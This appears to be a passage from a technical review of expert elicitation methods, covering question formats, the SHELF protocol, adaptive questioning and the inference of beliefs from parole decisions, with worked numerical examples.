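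Rejecting a displayed curve is better evidence of belief than accepting one, because the expert has to resist being anchored by it. *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* describes a workshop in which five experts forecast the change by 2035 in the rate of long-term illness among people over 85. They rejected a Student-t distribution because it was not skewed. They then accepted a log-normal distribution after the facilitator told them it ruled out any fall of more than 2 per cent. They thought such a fall was possible but unlikely enough to ignore.

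### Experiments on question formats

Bojke's team also compared two formats directly. The students played doctors in a simulated clinic. Each day they chose one of two pills for between 6 and 13 patients and saw how many recovered. Afterwards they gave a distribution for the proportion of all patients whom the better pill would help. Usually nobody knows what an expert really believes, but everything the students knew about the pills came from the game, so the researchers could calculate the distribution each student should have given. Each student played four times, using each format once with plentiful data and once with sparse data, and received more money for accurate answers.

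In one format, called bisection, the students stated a median and then quartiles, and in the other they placed chips in bins. Neither format noticeably biased the mean, but both produced the wrong spread. After 25 days of steady results, the students' standard deviations were typically 3.9 times too large. With about 240 patients, the correct standard deviation is roughly 0.03, so theirs was near 0.12. After ten days of results that varied much more from day to day, their standard deviations were about half the correct size.

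The students were not experienced experts, but their results show that the same people can be underconfident in one task and overconfident in another. This matters for corrections that rescale an expert's intervals by a fixed factor. An analyst who estimated the factor from the first task, where the intervals were too wide, would narrow the intervals in the second, where they were already too narrow.

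Bisection made the underconfidence somewhat worse when data were plentiful, and the formats gave similar spreads when data were sparse. The students found chips easier, and 65 per cent preferred them, against 32 per cent for bisection. However, chips are prone to the bias that Rakow and colleagues found, in which splitting a region into more bins raises the total probability people give it. O'Hagan saw a similar effect when course participants forecast China's medals at the next summer Olympics. They gave "less than 60" an average probability of 0.077 as one category and 0.104 when it was split into two. The sample was small, but the effect was in the same direction as in Rakow's much larger study.

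Other experiments compare questions that fix a value with questions that fix a probability. In *A Comparison of Two Probability Encoding Methods*, Abbas, Budescu and colleagues (2008) found a slight but consistent advantage for questions that fix a value. These questions gave more accurate and precise estimates, and the answers were more often in the right order. The questions were also slightly faster to answer, and most participants preferred them.

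The choice of fixed probabilities also affects how much errors in an expert's answers distort the estimated distribution. Suppose the expert's distribution is normal and each value she states has an independent error of one year. The analyst's estimate of her standard deviation then has an error of 0.4 years if she gives the 5th and 95th percentiles, 1.0 if she gives quartiles and 1.6 if she gives tertiles. The outer percentiles therefore seem preferable, provided people can judge them as well as the others.

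O'Hagan's taxi exercise suggests that people cannot reliably distinguish between high percentiles. Some participants first gave a time they were 95 per cent sure a drive to Heathrow would not exceed, and others first gave a time they were "almost sure" it would not exceed. Both groups answered about 90 minutes on average. If a driver's median is 45 minutes and the distribution is normal, treating 90 minutes as the 95th percentile gives a standard deviation of 27 minutes, while treating it as the 99.9th percentile gives 15 minutes.

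Experiments with real experts are rarer. *Quantifying Expert Opinion in the UK Water Industry* (Garthwaite and O'Hagan, 2000) reports one in which 32 experts from three companies assessed the cost of refurbishing pumping stations and the length of unrecorded sewers. The researchers varied the quantiles they asked for and scored the answers against the true values. They found that the size of a quantity predicted the distance between an expert's quantiles more accurately than it predicted the standard deviation.

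### What SHELF takes from the experiments

SHELF, the Sheffield elicitation framework, is a package of documents, templates and software that O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley developed for eliciting distributions from groups of experts. Each expert first writes down a lower and an upper limit, chosen so that the expert would be very surprised if the true value fell outside them. The facilitator asks the experts to imagine being told that the value lies just beyond a limit. Any expert who would believe this should widen the range. SHELF attaches no probability to these limits and does not normally use them to fit the distribution. Their purpose is to make experts consider extreme values before settling on a best guess.

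The experts then privately give a median and either quartiles or tertiles. SHELF also offers chips and bins but recommends against them, because the bins influence the answers and people may arrange the chips into a pleasing shape. It doesn't use fixed values at this stage, since a figure chosen by the facilitator could become an anchor.

After discussing their reasons, the experts agree on what a rational impartial observer would believe. The guidance recommends a new question format for this step, particularly one that asks for probabilities at fixed values, because experts who give medians twice tend to negotiate a compromise between their earlier figures. The facilitator chooses three values, aiming for a probability of 0.2 to 0.3 both below the lowest and above the highest. The probability below the middle value should be about 0.4 or 0.6, since 0.5 would invite a lazy answer.

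SHELF rests more on arguments about known biases than on comparisons of whole formats. Abbas and colleagues found that questions about fixed values worked slightly better, but SHELF postpones them because of anchoring, and no experiment described here compares the sizes of these two effects. O'Hagan explains the reasoning behind tertiles but gives no calibration results for them. Bojke, Soares and colleagues (2021), in *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making*, reviewed 16 sets of guidelines and found little empirical evidence for almost any choice of method. They did find support, mostly anecdotal, for asking for the lower limit, upper limit and median separately instead of asking for an interval all at once.

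### Choosing the next question by its value

When a computer runs the interview, it can choose each question in the light of the earlier answers:

1. Compute the posterior for the respondent's utilities.
2. For every possible question, calculate the probability of each answer and the posterior that would follow it.
3. Score the question by how much its answer should improve the final decision, or by how much it should reduce uncertainty.
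4. Ask the question with the highest score, update the posterior and start again.

Suppose the patient must receive treatment A or B. The utility gap, f(A) − f(B), has mean m = 0.2 and standard deviation s = 1, so the analyst would currently recommend A. The combined error in a choice has standard deviation τ = 1. Under the probit model, the patient chooses B with probability Φ(−z), where z = m/√(s² + τ²), and the mean gap would then become

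$$m-\frac{s^2}{\sqrt{s^2+\tau^2}}\,\frac{\varphi(z)}{\Phi(-z)},$$

where φ is the normal density. This gives a 0.44 probability of choosing B, after which the mean gap would be −0.43 and the recommendation would change. The expected value of information is the average gain from such changes, here 0.44 × 0.43 = 0.19.

Now suppose the analyst already knows the gap fairly well, with s = 0.2. The patient's answer is just as hard to predict, with a probability of 0.42 for B. But choosing B would lower the mean gap only from 0.20 to 0.16, so the recommendation would stay the same and the value of the question is zero. The question's expected reduction in uncertainty about the gap is also smaller, at about 0.02 bits compared with about 0.28 for the first question.

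The two scores can differ for questions about poor options. Asking a patient to compare two treatments they will almost certainly reject may reveal a lot about their utilities but have no value for the decision. An analyst who wants the whole utility function should use the reduction in uncertainty, while one who needs a single recommendation should use the value of information.

Bonilla and colleagues use a variant of the second score. For each item, they calculate the expected gain in utility over the current best item, counting any shortfall as zero. They then ask the question expected to raise the largest of these gains the most. The sushi experiment used about sixteen questions per person. Their method beat two others. One also calculated the value of information but treated every item's utility as independent and learned nothing from other people. Its sophisticated score did not make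 up for this poor prior, and it did worse than the other method, a simple rule that compares the current best item with the most uncertain one.

Ten items form 45 pairs, but a respondent who never makes mistakes can find the best item in nine comparisons by comparing each new item with the winner so far. An adaptive method is useful here only if it gives good recommendations sooner or can cope with errors. Bonilla and colleagues showed that an adaptive method can give good recommendations sooner. Their experiment did not test whether it can cope with errors, because they took the answers from complete rankings that people had already given, which cannot contain a cycle.

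Asking only about options that could really occur also reduces the number of questions needed. *Preference Exploration for Efficient Bayesian Optimization with Multiple Outcomes* (Lin, Astudillo and colleagues, 2022) covers cases where a person has to choose a design, such as a vehicle, by running slow experiments that each have several outcomes. Between rounds of experiments, the person compares pairs of outcomes, which can be hypothetical. One Gaussian process models the utility of the outcomes, and another predicts each design's outcomes. The program draws a plausible set of achievable outcomes from the second model and chooses pairs from that set. In simulations, the most successful strategies used these predictions, and the approach clearly beat methods that ask people to compare only completed designs.

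### When the response model is wrong

Every score depends on the assumed probability of each answer. Suppose the patient's utility gap between A and B is 0.25 and the error in each choice has a standard deviation of 1, but the program assumes a standard deviation of 0.1. The patient chooses A in about 60 of 100 answers. Starting from a prior with standard deviation 1, the program estimates a gap of 0.025 with a standard deviation of 0.013. This makes a moderate preference look like a near-tie, and the true gap is more than seventeen standard deviations from the estimate. A rule that always asks the question with the least predictable answer will keep returning to this pair because the next answer is still hard to predict, even as the reported uncertainty continues to fall.

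Bonilla and colleagues avoid this loop by removing each pair from the list once the respondent has compared it. Because the program never repeats a question, it cannot measure the respondent's random error directly. The researchers also save computing time by keeping the noise level learned from earlier respondents fixed during the interview, so an unusually careless respondent would get the same noise setting as everyone else.

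A wrong response model can also make the program prefer a biased format. Suppose the analyst wants to estimate one utility, with a prior standard deviation of 0.2. Standard gambles have random errors of 0.1 and a shared bias of 0.1, while trade-off questions have random errors of 0.2 and no bias. The program chooses whichever question adds more precision. The table shows its calculations with and without a term for the gamble bias, which has a prior standard deviation of 0.1.

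| Next question | Precision added, bias omitted | Precision added, bias included |
|---|---|---|
| First gamble | 100 | 50 |
| Second gamble | 100 | 17 |
| Any trade-off question | 25 | 25 |

Without the bias term, the program always selects another gamble question. After twenty questions, it reports a standard deviation of 0.022, but the estimate is about 0.1 too high. With the bias term, it selects one gamble question and then only trade-off questions. After twenty questions, the standard deviation is 0.043, and nearly all the information has come from the unbiased trade-off format. The program can make this switch only because the analyst specified that one format might be biased and the other was not. If both might be biased, the analyst should include a bias term for each.

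### Random order and stopping rules

Randomising the order of questions for each respondent can reduce the error that order effects cause in a group's average answer. Suppose one order raises every answer by 0.05 and the reverse order lowers it by 0.05. If all respondents see the same order, their average is off by 0.05 however many take part. If each of 100 respondents is randomly given one of the two orders, the error in the average has a standard deviation of 0.005. A single expert's answers would still be off by 0.05, and randomisation would not remove a bias common to both orders.

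Adaptive questioning makes order effects harder to detect because each question depends on the earlier answers, so respondents with different preferences see different sequences. An analyst can have the program choose some questions at random, perhaps one in five. Repeating some of these and asking others in a second format would also provide consistency checks that the program would otherwise skip as a poor use of time.

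Bonilla and colleagues leave open when to stop asking questions. The natural rule of stopping once the posterior standard deviation falls below a target ends the interview too early if the response model is overconfident. In the example with gambles and trade-offs, with a target of 0.05, a program that ignored the bias would stop after four questions with an estimate about 0.09 too high, while one that allowed for the bias would ask fourteen.

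Another rule is to stop when no question has any expected value, but an answer that has no value by itself may be useful when combined with a later one. Suppose the gap between A and a third treatment, C, has mean 1.2 and standard deviation 1, with τ = 1. If the patient chooses C once, the mean gap still favours A by 0.21, but a second choice of C puts C ahead by 0.23. A program that looks only one question ahead would stop too early. Before stopping under either rule, the analyst can test whether the model predicts the answers to the questions set aside. If it predicts them badly, the reported uncertainty is too small. Good predictions are weaker evidence that the reported uncertainty is right, because a bias that affects all the answers would also make the new ones easy to predict.

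### Inferring beliefs from decisions

Experts also make decisions as part of their work, and these offer a route to their beliefs that involves no questions at all. Falconer (2024), in *Eliciting Expert Uncertainty from Decision Making*, considers an expert who takes a preventive decision Y, such as refusing parole, to avoid an event A, such as a new crime. If X is the information about a case, the proposal is that

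$$P(A\mid X)\approx P(Y\mid X),$$

where the left side is the expert's own probability. The analyst fits a statistical model to past decisions and uses its prediction for a new case as the expert's distribution.

The expert needs no training in probability, and a real decision with serious consequences may receive more thought than a hypothetical question. The expert also isn't anchored by an interviewer's figure. *Eliciting Informative Priors by Modelling Expert Decision Making* (2023) acknowledges that the experts' own biases may remain. *Utilising Deep Learning to Elicit Expert Uncertainty* (2025) extends the approach to decisions based on more complex data, such as the images that pathologists use to diagnose cancer.

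Falconer tested the idea on 9,580 first parole hearings in New York, using a Bayesian logistic regression on details such as age, crime and sentence. The model predicted about 79.5 per cent of decisions correctly, a modest improvement on the 72.7 per cent it would have got right by always predicting refusal.

The larger difficulty is inferring beliefs from decisions. Suppose a board refuses parole whenever it puts the risk of a new crime above 0.3, and its estimate for a given kind of prisoner varies between hearings with a standard deviation of 0.05. If its average estimate is 0.35, it refuses 84 per cent of the time, and the method gives a risk of 0.84. For one man convicted of driving under the influence, Falconer obtained a distribution with a mean of 0.994 and a standard deviation of 0.002. Under the assumptions above, a refusal rate of 0.994 would mean that the board put his risk at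 about 0.43 on average. The narrow spread reflects how precisely the model estimates the board's refusal rate. Data from more hearings would narrow it further, even if the board were no surer about the prisoner.

To infer the board's belief from its decisions, the analyst would have to know the level of risk at which it refuses parole and whether it also refuses for other reasons, such as the seriousness of the crime. The analyst cannot separate these influences using the decisions alone, just as they cannot separate utility from bias using only a patient's answers.

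The data can still show what influences the decisions. When Falconer changed only a prisoner's recorded ethnicity, the fitted distribution shifted clearly. Leaving ethnicity out of the model also changed the distributions, while leaving out age or gender made little difference. Falconer notes that ethnicity may stand in for something missing from the records, such as socioeconomic status, so removing it could also remove information that the boards used legitimately. These tests would not detect a tendency to overestimate everyone's risk. Later crimes could expose it, but only among the 27 per cent of prisoners whom the boards released, and only when the police caught those who reoffended.
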